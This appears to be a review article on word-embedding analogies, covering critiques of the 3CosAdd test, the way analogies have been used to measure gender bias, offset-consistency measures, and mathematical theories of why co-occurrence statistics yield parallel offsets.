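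Reversing a question only flips the sign of the offset, so a constant offset should work equally well in both directions. But reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and states, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%, partly because the reversed questions can have more than one good answer. If *Illinois* is to *Chicago* as *California* is to something, Los Angeles is as good an answer as Sacramento, but the test accepts only one city. The capitals of common countries don't have this ambiguity, and accuracy on them still fell from 90% to 53%. Across relations, the change in 3CosAdd's score correlated at 0.72 with the change in the score for *c* alone. Much of the difference between the two directions therefore depends on whether the right answer is a close neighbour of the word in the question.

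### Letting the rule return a question word

Linzen also ran 3CosAdd without excluding the question words. The nearest word to *b* − *a* + *c* was *c* for 93% of the questions and *b* for another 5%, so it was almost never the right answer. As Linzen points out, a programmer built the exclusion into the rule, although a person would also avoid repeating a word from the question. Correct answers that depend on the exclusion are weak evidence about where the vectors lie.

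Other researchers found large drops with published vectors. In *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018), GloVe's score on the Google set fell from 71.9% to 19.4%. In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019), word2vec's score fell from 74% to 21%. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used BATS, a test balanced across four groups of relations, and GloVe's score fell from 26% to 6%. Even on inflections, the group on which offsets work best, it fell from 60% to 11%.

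Schluter also objects to a second convention, scaling every vector to length 1 before the test. GloVe's 300-number vectors have an average length of about 5, and without scaling, longer vectors count for more in the sum. Skipping the scaling lowered their score on the Google set from 71.9% to 65.3%, and the score for 50-number vectors from 46.2% to 20.6%. Schluter concludes that much of the success came from placing all the vectors on a sphere. This objection is weaker than the one about excluded words, because the original claim concerned scaled vectors. Also, when the rule is allowed to return words from the question, the 300-number vectors do slightly better without scaling (25.9%) than with it (19.4%).

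### Distance between a word and its partner

If 3CosAdd mostly searches the neighbourhood of *c*, it should fail when the right answer is far away. Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the cosine between *c* and the right answer, and found exactly this pattern. Some of their results were:

| Cosine between *c* and the answer | Correct, GloVe | Correct, word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
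| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% |

In about 42% of the questions, *c* was not among the 90 nearest neighbours of the right answer in GloVe, and 3CosAdd got only 6.5% of these questions right.

The table does not prove that distance causes the failures. Inflected forms of a word are both close together and regularly related, so they would fill the lower rows even if regularity were what mattered. Another example from Rogers and colleagues keeps the distance fixed by asking for *remarry*, given *marry*, with ten different example pairs. *Apply* : *reapply* gave the right answer. *Tell* : *retell* gave *betrothed*, *acquire* : *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, and *adjust* : *readjust* gave *marrying*. The offset clearly affects which neighbour of *marry* ranks first, but it differs from pair to pair, even for a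 relation as regular as adding *re-*.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that an analogy score mostly reflects whether words' vectors happen to be close to those of the partners the test makers chose. A noun has a plural, synonyms, a category, parts and often a typical colour, and these cannot all be its nearest neighbours.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Some wrong answers come from flaws in the test. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) identifies three assumptions behind the usual scoring. The first is that each question has a single answer. *Flu* is to *nausea* as *fever* is to *cough*, but *light-headedness* would also be correct, and a rule that returns one word must miss the other. The second is that both pairs have only the intended relation. *Brother* : *sister* and *husband* : *wife* both pair a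 male word with a female one, but the first pair are also siblings and the second are married, and all of these relations can affect the offsets. The third is that the example narrows down the answer. *Apricot* : *stone* pairs a whole with its part, so a trumpet's mouthpiece, valves and slide are all possible answers.

To see how much the assumption of a single right answer matters, they built a test of 61,250 questions on 25 relations from a medical terminology database. About a quarter of the questions had several right answers. Accepting all of them raised average accuracy by at most about one percentage point for each of five sets of vectors, and it stayed between 10% and 12%. The assumption is therefore a real fault, but it explains little of the low score on this test. Some errors were of a familiar kind, such as answering *endoderm* with *embryonic endoderm* when the example pair was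 *acute inflammations* : *acutely inflamed*. The answer is a close neighbour of *endoderm* but has nothing to do with the example.

### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers also affected a well-known claim about social bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used analogies to look for gender stereotypes in word vectors. Its questionnaire gave raters "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype. The version "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became a standard illustration of biased vectors.

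Nissim and colleagues point out that the usual rule makes the unbiased answer impossible. *Doctor* is in the question, so 3CosAdd cannot return it, wherever the vectors lie. They changed the program to allow it and got these answers from word2vec:

| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ? | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* : *doctor* :: *she* : ? | *nurse* | *doctor* |
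| *man* : *computer programmer* :: *woman* : ? | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

The last column does not show that the vectors are free of bias either. With question words allowed, 3CosAdd also answers that man is to king as woman is to king, which does not show that the vectors contain nothing about gender. The rule tends to return a question word whatever the vectors encode, so neither version of the test establishes whether they are biased. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, citing evidence from other methods, but object to using analogies to measure them.

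They also show that such questions are ambiguous. The ten best answers for *woman* include *obstetrician* and *midwife* as well as *gynecologist*, all of whom treat women. When they asked "*man* is to *doctor* as *dog* is to what?", they got *veterinarian*. The pair *man* and *doctor* may therefore represent a patient and the person who treats them, rather than a person and their job.

Technical settings also change the answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different rule, which compares the directions of offsets and considers only words within a set distance of each other. They kept only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded *gynecologist*, at number 51,839. With these settings, the answer to the question about *doctor* is *midwife*. It becomes *nurse* with 10,000 words, *gynecologist* with 100,000, and *doctors* with 10,000 words and a tighter distance limit.

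A researcher who expects a stereotype can usually find one somewhere in the list of answers. Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally run the question backwards and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Nissim and colleagues found that one answer reported in a later version of Manzini and colleagues' paper had an average rank of 7,172 in the list.

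### Learning a relation from many pairs

A single example pair is a poor guide if words have quirks of their own. *Queen* is also a rock band, for instance, so its offset from *king* contains more than gender. Drozd and colleagues therefore averaged the offsets of all the available example pairs, a method they call 3CosAvg. Given *n* pairs, it returns the word nearest to

$$c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-a_i)$$

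They compared it with LRCos, their classifier-based method. For a question about the capital of France, LRCos looks for a word that belongs to the same class as *Tokyo* and is close to *France*. The classifier learns from the answers in the example pairs, such as *Tokyo* and *Beijing*, as positive examples. The other halves of the pairs, such as *Japan* and *China*, serve as negative examples, along with random words. Each time, Drozd and colleagues held out two of the 50 pairs in a relation and trained on the rest. With GloVe vectors, they got these scores on BATS:

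| Group | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 59.9% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| Word formation | 10.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Dictionary relations | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| World knowledge | 31.5% | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The gain from averaging is only indirect evidence of a shared offset obscured by noise. The average of the offsets equals the average of the *b* words minus the average of the *a* words, so matching the countries with the wrong capitals would not change it. 3CosAvg therefore moves *c* towards the right class of words and relies on similarity to *c* to pick the right member, much like LRCos.

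Using more examples does not always improve accuracy. In their medical test, Newman-Griffis and colleagues averaged the offsets from a word to all of its valid partners, and GloVe's accuracy on a relation between drugs and their acid or base forms fell from 62% to 40%.

Rogers and colleagues put LRCos through the same controls as 3CosAdd. It scored 44.3% on BATS with the question words excluded and 44.7% with them allowed, so excluding them made little difference. This makes sense, since a classifier that has learned to recognize capitals will reject *France*. But accuracy still depended on how close the answer was to *c*, rising from 1.8% when their cosine was below 0.1 to 88.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. The LRCos results therefore answer criticism of the vectors, but not of the offsets.

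### Classifying the offsets themselves

One can also test whether an offset reveals which relation it came from, without searching for a missing word. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) collected 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations, computed each pair's offset, and grouped similar offsets into clusters without using the relation labels. They scored how well the clusters matched the relations from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Word2vec scored about 0.36, and GloVe and compressed count vectors about 0.31. In a two-dimensional plot of sample pairs, many of the grammatical relations, such as *know* : *knew*, formed tight clusters.

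Classifiers trained on labelled offsets were very accurate when every test pair belonged to one of the known relations, but did poorly when the test also included random word pairs. Adding artificially made negative examples to the training data substantially improved the results on this second test.

The failure on random pairs suggests that the classifiers had partly learned what kinds of words appear in a relation. An offset from an animal to a body part can look much the same whether or not the animal has that part. To show that offsets encode the relation itself, an experiment must compare correctly matched pairs with mismatched pairs from the same two classes.

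### Separating parallel classes from matched pairs

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, made this comparison, after first working out algebraically what 3CosAdd rewards. If *d* is the right answer, let $o=b-a$ be the offset of the example and $o'=d-c$ the offset of the pair to complete. Apart from a division by the vectors' lengths, the score of *d* is

$$(c+o)\cdot d = c\cdot d + o\cdot o' + o\cdot c$$

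The first term measures how similar *c* is to its partner *d*, and the second measures how well the two offsets align. The third does not depend on *d*. On BATS with word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term was large. The second was almost always smaller, though it was positive on average for every relation.

The same algebra explains why question words win when the rule allows them. For vectors of length 1, *d* beats *c* only if

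$$o\cdot o' > 1-\cos(c,d)$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $o'$, so if the two offsets are equally long, the condition holds only if their cosine is above 0.5, whatever their length. Rogers and colleagues and Schluter had suggested that the question words rank first because offsets are short, as in the example with *cat* and *dog*. Fournier and colleagues reject this explanation because a short offset would also have less distance to cover. They found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors, and that the question words rank first because the offsets are not parallel enough.

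Even parallel offsets may not encode a relation. In a second toy example, *France* is at (1, 0), *China* at (1, 1), *Paris* at (11, 0) and *Beijing* at (11, 1). The offsets from each country to its own capital are both (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. The mismatched offsets, (10, 1) from *France* to *Beijing* and (10, −1) from *China* to *Paris*, still have a cosine of 0.98. The countries lie in one region and the capitals in another, so every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction.

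Schluter had raised a related worry. Swapping the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman* keeps both among the nationalities and leaves the average similarity within the group unchanged, but it breaks the analogy with *Danish* and *French*, so grouping similar words together does not by itself produce analogies. The matching need not be left to chance, though, because *Dane* presumably occurs near *Denmark* more often than *Frenchman* does, and the swap would make skip-gram's predictions worse. Schluter also warns about the popular plots in which lines from countries to capitals look parallel. These plots project the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most, so if the two groups form separate clusters, the lines will look roughly parallel whichever words they join.

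Fournier and colleagues therefore proposed two measures. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of *N* word pairs that share a relation:

$$\text{OCS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(o_i,o_j)$$

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares these cosines with those from shuffled pairs, such as *France* with *Beijing*. It is the probability that two real offsets, drawn at random, have a higher cosine than two shuffled ones, averaged over 50 shuffles. If the matching makes no difference, the PCS is 0.5, and if real offsets are always more parallel, it is 1. For word2vec on BATS, the scores were:

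| Group | OCS, real pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS, real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Shuffled pairs had a PCS of 0.5 in every group, as expected, and pairs of random words had an OCS of zero. All four groups of real pairs had a PCS above 0.5, so their offsets do have some regularity despite the critics' results, but it is weak. Even for inflections, the average cosine between offsets was only 0.295, well short of the 0.5 needed to beat *c*. For world knowledge, shuffling lowered the OCS only from 0.198 to 0.170. Most of the parallelism in that group therefore comes from the positions of whole classes of words, and little comes from how each country is matched with its own capital.

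The PCS also reverses some of the rankings from 3CosAdd. With 3CosAdd, word2vec scores higher on world knowledge (20%) than on word formation (16%), but with the PCS it scores clearly higher on word formation. Numberbatch, a set of vectors that also draws on a database of general knowledge, gets only 36% on inflections with 3CosAdd, compared with word2vec's 69%. Its PCS on the same relations is 0.924, the highest of the six sets of vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested.

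These results weaken the 3CosAdd comparison, in which colours scored higher than categories. BATS puts things and their colours in the world-knowledge group and things and their categories in the dictionary group, the two groups with the lowest pairing consistency. Each published average covers ten relations, so the averages don't show whether either relation has a consistent offset.

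## Why co-occurrence statistics produce parallel offsets

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found that correctly matched word pairs have more parallel offsets than shuffled pairs, a small but real effect. Word2vec learns only from which words occur near which others, so the parallelism must come from these co-occurrences, and there are several mathematical theories of how.

### The table that word2vec approximates

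Skip-gram training raises the dot product *w*·*c* between a word's centre vector *w* and a neighbour's context vector *c*, and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) calculates what these dot products would be if each could be optimized independently.

Suppose a pair occurs *n* times in the text and *m* times among the random pairs. With $x=w\cdot c$, its share of the training objective is

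$$n\log\sigma(x)+m\log\sigma(-x)$$

This is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when $n\,\sigma(-x)=m\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, the best dot product is $\log(n/m)$. With *k* negative words per real pair, *m* is on average *k* times the number of co-occurrences that chance predicts, so

$$w\cdot c=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

A pair that co-occurs 16 times, when two would be expected by chance, has a PMI of log 8, or 2.08 (using natural logarithms). With five negative words per real pair, the program also trains on about ten random copies of the pair, so the best dot product is log(16/10), or 0.47. The function σ converts 0.47 to a probability of 0.62, the share of the 26 copies that are real.

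In effect, skip-gram factorizes a table of PMI values, approximating a large table by the product of two thinner ones. The thinner tables hold too few numbers to reproduce the large one exactly. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table with about 36 billion entries, while two sets of vectors with 500 numbers per word contain only about 190 million numbers. With one negative word per real pair, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 29.4% at 500 numbers per word and by 7.4% at 1,000. The objective penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones.

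Levy and Goldberg also factorized the table directly, after setting its negative values to zero. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation of a given size, weighting all entries equally. The vectors were at least as good as word2vec's for measuring how similar two words are, but worse for solving analogies. They guessed that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives more weight to frequent pairs.

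### From ratios of probabilities to a parallelogram

If the dot products are PMI values, a condition on the text is enough to produce a parallelogram. Let $p(x\mid\textit{king})$ be the probability that a word near *king* is *x*. The condition is that, for every context word *x*,

$$\frac{p(x\mid\textit{king})}{p(x\mid\textit{queen})}\approx\frac{p(x\mid\textit{man})}{p(x\mid\textit{woman})}$$

These made-up probabilities satisfy it:

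| Context word | near *king* | near *queen* | Ratio | near *man* | near *woman* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *throne* | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| *her* | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.25 |

*Throne* appears far more often near *king* and *queen* than near *man* and *woman*, but equally often near both words within each pair. *Her* appears more often near *queen* than near *king*, and more often near *woman* than near *man* by the same factor.

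To get from here to the vectors, take the logarithm of both sides. Because PMI(*w*, *x*) is the logarithm of $p(x\mid w)/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ cancels, an exact version of the condition becomes

$$\text{PMI}(\textit{king},x)-\text{PMI}(\textit{queen},x)=\text{PMI}(\textit{man},x)-\text{PMI}(\textit{woman},x)$$

Now replace each PMI with the dot product from Levy and Goldberg's result. The log *k* terms cancel too, leaving

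$$(\textit{king}-\textit{queen}-\textit{man}+\textit{woman})\cdot c_x=0\quad\text{for every }x$$

The vector in brackets is therefore perpendicular to every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so *king* − *queen* equals *man* − *woman*.

The derivation is sound, but real text and vectors only roughly meet its conditions. The word *guitar* presumably violates the ratio condition because Queen is also a rock band, and a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce the whole PMI table. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) point out in *RAND-WALK* that the error in approximating PMI by dot products appears larger than the gap between the best answer to an analogy question and the runner-up, so in principle it could make the method fail completely. A satisfactory theory has to explain why the ratio condition should hold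 even roughly, and why compressing the table doesn't destroy the result.

### Earlier explanations and their assumptions

Arora and colleagues start from a model of how text comes about. A hidden "discourse vector" represents the current topic and drifts slowly as the text goes on. At each step, the chance of producing a word is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between its vector and the discourse vector. Nearby words therefore share a topic. The key assumption is that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they point in all directions about equally often. It follows that, for vectors with *d* numbers,

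$$\text{PMI}(w,w')\approx\frac{w\cdot w'}{d}$$

This result holds for vectors with few dimensions, whereas Levy and Goldberg's needs enough dimensions for a perfect fit. Having few dimensions even helps with analogies, because tens of thousands of context words each provide one noisy equation about an offset with only a few hundred unknowns, so much of the error averages out.

Arora and colleagues found in their experiments that word vectors are fairly evenly spread. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, dispute the assumption that the vectors have no preferred direction. If that were true, words would vary equally along every dimension, but the PMI table for Wikipedia has a few strong patterns of variation and many weak ones. The strong patterns also correspond to recognizable meanings, which would be odd if meaning had no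 effect on the geometry.

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, address the related question of why adding the vectors for *man* and *royal* gives a vector close to the one for *king*. Their main idealization is that word frequencies are uniform, which exact additivity requires. In real text, frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are extremely common and most are rare.

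Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, work with the distances between words. They add log *p*(*x*, *y*) to the PMI of two words, which gives

$$\text{csPMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)^2}{p(x)\,p(y)}=\log\big[p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\big]$$

In a space that reproduces the co-occurrence table exactly, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as their csPMI rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so *king* and *queen* must have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*. The four words must also lie in one plane, because four points can have equal opposite sides and still form a twisted shape. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, consider it unlikely that real vectors meet this second condition, because their offsets are only weakly parallel.

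### Paraphrases as an explanation

*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) replaces the ratio condition with a claim about pairs of words. It defines one set of words as a paraphrase of another if nearly the same words appear around both sets. For instance, *king* might paraphrase the pair *man* and *royal*. The equation *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen* then corresponds to the claim that the pair *king* and *woman* paraphrases the pair *man* and *queen*.

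Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives the step that turns this into vector addition. The PMI between a pair of words {*a*, *b*} and a context word *c* is

$$\text{PMI}(\{a,b\},c)=\text{PMI}(a,c)+\text{PMI}(b,c)+\log\frac{p(\{a,b\}\mid c)}{p(a\mid c)\,p(b\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(\{a,b\})}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The last two terms measure how strongly *a* and *b* depend on each other, near *c* and in the text as a whole. If these terms are small or cancel out, the PMI values of *king* and *woman* add up to about the same as those of *man* and *queen*. Allen and Hospedales extend this to word2vec by assuming that its word vectors are a linear transformation of the rows of the PMI table.

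Fournier and Dunbar tested the account on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. The linear assumption was roughly right, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the actual vectors and those predicted from PMI for the 10,000 most frequent words. There was much less support for the paraphrases, because only 16% of the pairs that BATS requires, such as *king* and *woman*, occurred together within a window of five words. The rest have no shared surrounding words from which to define a paraphrase. Yet word2vec vectors trained on this text with the same window scored as well as usual on BATS.

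For the pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar measured how closely the words around one pair matched the words around its supposed paraphrase, then ranked that match against those for all 100 million pairs of frequent words. A good paraphrase should rank near the top. In 29 of the 30 BATS relations tested, the average rank was worse than one million. The dependence errors, which the account needs to be small or to cancel, were also three to nine times as large as the paraphrase errors.

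A larger corpus might supply the missing co-occurrences and make the estimates less noisy. That would help the account as an idealized theory, but it would not explain these particular vectors, whose analogies came from the small corpus. Their regularities must come from a pattern that can be detected without direct examples of the four words together.

*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) supports looking for that pattern in the text rather than in word2vec's particular formula. According to its main theorem, training on co-occurrences can produce parallel offsets with any "push-pull" objective, which pulls co-occurring words together and pushes other words apart.

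### Learning one pattern at a time

Levy and Goldberg's formula describes an optimum that word2vec cannot reach with a few hundred numbers per word. Karkada and colleagues instead worked out where training ends up, by replacing the word2vec loss with a simpler function that is nearly equal to it for small dot products. For a real pair, the loss is log(1 + $e^{-x}$), and for a random pair it is log(1 + $e^x$). Near *x* = 0, these are, up to a constant and an overall factor of one half,

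$$\frac{x^2}{4}-x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x^2}{4}+x$$

They call this a quartic approximation because *x* is a product of vector entries, so squaring it gives fourth powers. They also use one vector per word instead of two.

Suppose the pair *i*, *j* has probability *P* in the text and probability *Q* by chance. Weighting the two expressions by *P* and *Q* and completing the square gives

$$P\Big(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\Big)+Q\Big(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\Big)=\frac{P+Q}{4}\,(x-M^*)^2+\text{constant},\qquad M^*=\frac{2(P-Q)}{P+Q}$$

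So each dot product has a target value, $M^*$. It is close to the PMI when a pair is about as frequent as chance predicts, but differs greatly for pairs that never occur together:

| Observed ÷ expected co-occurrences | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | −∞ | −0.69 | 0 | 0.18 | 2.08 |
| $M^*$ | −2 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.56 |

The factor *P* + *Q* gives frequent pairs more weight. Karkada and colleagues adjust the sampling weights to remove it, much as word2vec discards many occurrences of common words. Training then becomes an unweighted matrix factorization, which means finding vectors whose dot products have the smallest total squared difference from the corresponding $M^*$ values.

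The best word vectors are built from the table's strongest eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table of word pairs assigns a number *v*(*i*) to each word *i* and has a strength λ, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector contributes λ*v*(*i*)*v*(*j*) to the entry for words *i* and *j*, and the table is the sum of these contributions. If an eigenvector gives positive numbers to government words and negative numbers to sports words, it raises the entries for two government words or two sports words and lowers the entries for one of each. The best vectors with 200 numbers per word use the 200 strongest eigenvectors, and word *i* gets the number $\sqrt{\lambda}\,v(i)$ from each one.

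When the starting vectors are very small, training acquires these patterns one after another. The time for each is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2}$$

where $s_0^2$ is the small initial variance along that pattern. A pattern with half the eigenvalue takes about twice as long, so stopping early has much the same effect as using fewer numbers per word. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns concerned biography (*jones*, *scott*, *frank*), government (*council*, *national*) and geography (*adjacent*, *located*). Later ones were harder to interpret. In word2vec itself, the patterns overlap a little during training, and experiments that changed one simplification at a time traced the cleaner separation to the equal weights, not to the quartic loss. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive a similar order of learning, strongest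 patterns first, for a simplified model of next-word prediction.

Karkada and colleagues checked the approximation by training several kinds of vectors on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. The MEN test measures how well a model's similarity rankings correlate with people's.

| Vectors | Google analogies | MEN similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
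| Quartic approximation | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Direct factorization of $M^*$ | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Direct factorization of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Direct factorization of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The PMI table scores so badly because PMI falls towards minus infinity for pairs that rarely or never occur together, and a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on these extreme values. $M^*$ can't fall below −2, so its factorization has capacity left for the patterns that matter. Factorizing $M^*$ with equal weights also comes within two percentage points of word2vec, which is evidence against Levy and Goldberg's guess about frequent pairs.

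### Signal and noise in the offsets

Karkada and colleagues examined the offsets of each relation in the Google set, such as *went* − *going*. They found that the offsets behave like random vectors with a shared component added to each. For about 30 word pairs at a time, they computed the dot products between all the offsets and took the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Unrelated offsets would give a broad spread of eigenvalues, and identical offsets would give only one nonzero eigenvalue. The real matrices had a broad spread plus one eigenvalue well above the rest, which corresponded almost entirely to the average offset.

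The signal-to-noise ratio here is the largest eigenvalue divided by the average of the nonzero eigenvalues. The shared component comes mainly from a few strong patterns, and for *went* and *going*, many of these patterns concern history or change over time. As the number of dimensions grows, the vectors therefore gain signal at first and mostly noise later. Relations with a higher peak ratio also had higher analogy scores.

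This account helps explain why 3CosAdd scores can be high even when offsets are only weakly parallel. When Karkada and colleagues added dimensions, the average cosine between *b* − *a* + *c* and the correct answer dropped sharply, but accuracy often remained high. The extra dimensions move all the words further apart, so *Tokyo* can be far from *Paris* − *France* + *Japan* and still be the nearest word.

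The component that the offsets share is weaker evidence for a relation between individual words, because pairing the words differently would not change the average offset. A theory must also describe what *king* shares with *queen* in particular to explain why correctly matched pairs have more parallel offsets than mismatched ones.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues propose that a word's co-occurrences depend on its attributes, such as royal or not royal, and female or male. They take the idea from psychology experiments in which people list the features of things. In the simplest version, each attribute is either +1 or −1, every combination of values corresponds to a word, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others.

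Independence here means that the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences for two words is a product with one factor per attribute. If the two values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + *s* when the two words agree on it and 1 − *s* when they differ. The number *s*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute's signal.

Take two attributes, royal with *s* = 0.6 and female with *s* = 0.2. *King* and *queen* agree on the first and differ on the second, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, which means that they occur together 28% more often than chance predicts. The full table is:

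| | *king* | *queen* | *man* | *woman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| *queen* | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| *man* | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| *woman* | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

The ratio condition holds exactly in this table. Dividing the *king* column by the *queen* column gives 1.5 in the rows for *king* and *man*, and 0.67 in the rows for *queen* and *woman*. Dividing the *man* column by the *woman* column gives the same four numbers, because the royal factor cancels.

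Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If *a* and *b* are the two words' values for an attribute, *ab* is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so the logarithm of the attribute's factor is

$$\log P(a,b)=\delta+\gamma ab$$

Here δ + γ must equal log(1 + *s*), and δ − γ must equal log(1 − *s*). Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving gives

$$\gamma=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

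This is 0.69 for royal and 0.20 for female. With *r* and *f* for a word's values on the two attributes, the PMI of words *i* and *j* is

$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=\text{constant}+0.69\,r_ir_j+0.20\,f_if_j$$

Apart from the constant, which is the same for every pair and cannot affect an offset, this is a dot product. Each word's vector is ($\sqrt{0.69}\,r$, $\sqrt{0.20}\,f$):

| Word | Royal | Female | Vector |
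|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | +1 | −1 | (0.83, −0.45) |
| *queen* | +1 | +1 | (0.83, 0.45) |
| *man* | −1 | −1 | (−0.83, −0.45) |
| *woman* | −1 | +1 | (−0.83, 0.45) |

The offset from *man* to *woman* is (0, 0.90), and so is the offset from *king* to *queen*. Offsets also match with any number of attributes, because each word's vector is an affine function of them: a constant plus, for each attribute, a fixed vector multiplied by the attribute's value. Changing one attribute therefore always adds the same offset. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the formula gains a term proportional to *a* + *b*, but the vectors are still affine in the attributes.

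The logarithm is essential. The raw ratio for two words is

$$(1+s_1r_ir_j)(1+s_2f_if_j)=1+s_1r_ir_j+s_2f_if_j+s_1s_2(r_if_i)(r_jf_j)$$

The last term adds a coordinate for the product of the two attributes, which rises from *king* to *queen* but falls from *man* to *woman*. With all coordinates kept, the cosine between those offsets drops from 1 to 0.25. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues also got better analogy scores by factorizing the logarithm than by factorizing the raw ratios. This is compatible with the 8.4% for direct factorization of PMI, because that low score came from pairs that almost never occur together. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio, which kept the logarithms for such pairs from becoming extreme.

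### Why weak attributes disappear first

In this model, each attribute is one of the patterns that a factorization finds. With *d* attributes there are $2^d$ words, and when the two values of each attribute are equally common, an attribute's eigenvalue is $2^d\gamma$. In the example, the eigenvalue is 2.8 for royal and 0.8 for female. If the vectors have only one dimension, the better fit keeps royal. *King* and *queen* then share the vector 0.83, and *man* and *woman* share −0.83. The question "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" no longer has a unique answer, because the offset from *man* to *woman* is zero and *king* and *queen* have the same vector.

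For a small signal, γ is almost equal to *s*, so an attribute with *s* = 0.02 would have an eigenvalue about 35 times smaller than royal's. That attribute would be the first lost when the vectors have few dimensions and, by Karkada and colleagues' formula, among the last learned in training. This is one possible reason word vectors might encode some attributes poorly.

The model also predicts that different relations need different numbers of dimensions. In simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strength, accuracy on the raw ratios depended strongly on both the attribute and the number of dimensions. With the logarithms of the ratios, accuracy reached 100% for every attribute once the vectors had at least eight dimensions.

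### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

The exact result depends on clean statistics and a complete vocabulary, so Korchinski and colleagues tested what happens without them. They first added independent random noise to every entry of the table. The noise has no consistent pattern across words, so its largest eigenvalue grows only with the square root of the number of words, while the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words. In a table of 256 words, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a largest eigenvalue of about 32, compared with 177 for an attribute as strong as royal in the example. Analogies still worked at this noise level when the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. With too many dimensions, accuracy fell because the additional dimensions contained only noise. The signal-to-noise ratio of offsets between real word vectors also falls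 when there are too many dimensions.

Languages also lack words for most combinations of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues started with the 4,096 words that 12 attributes allow, kept a random 15%, and added some noise. Dropping the other words deletes over 97% of the table's entries, yet the vectors still completed analogies very well once they had 12 dimensions. For this to work, the number of remaining words only has to be much larger than the number of attributes.

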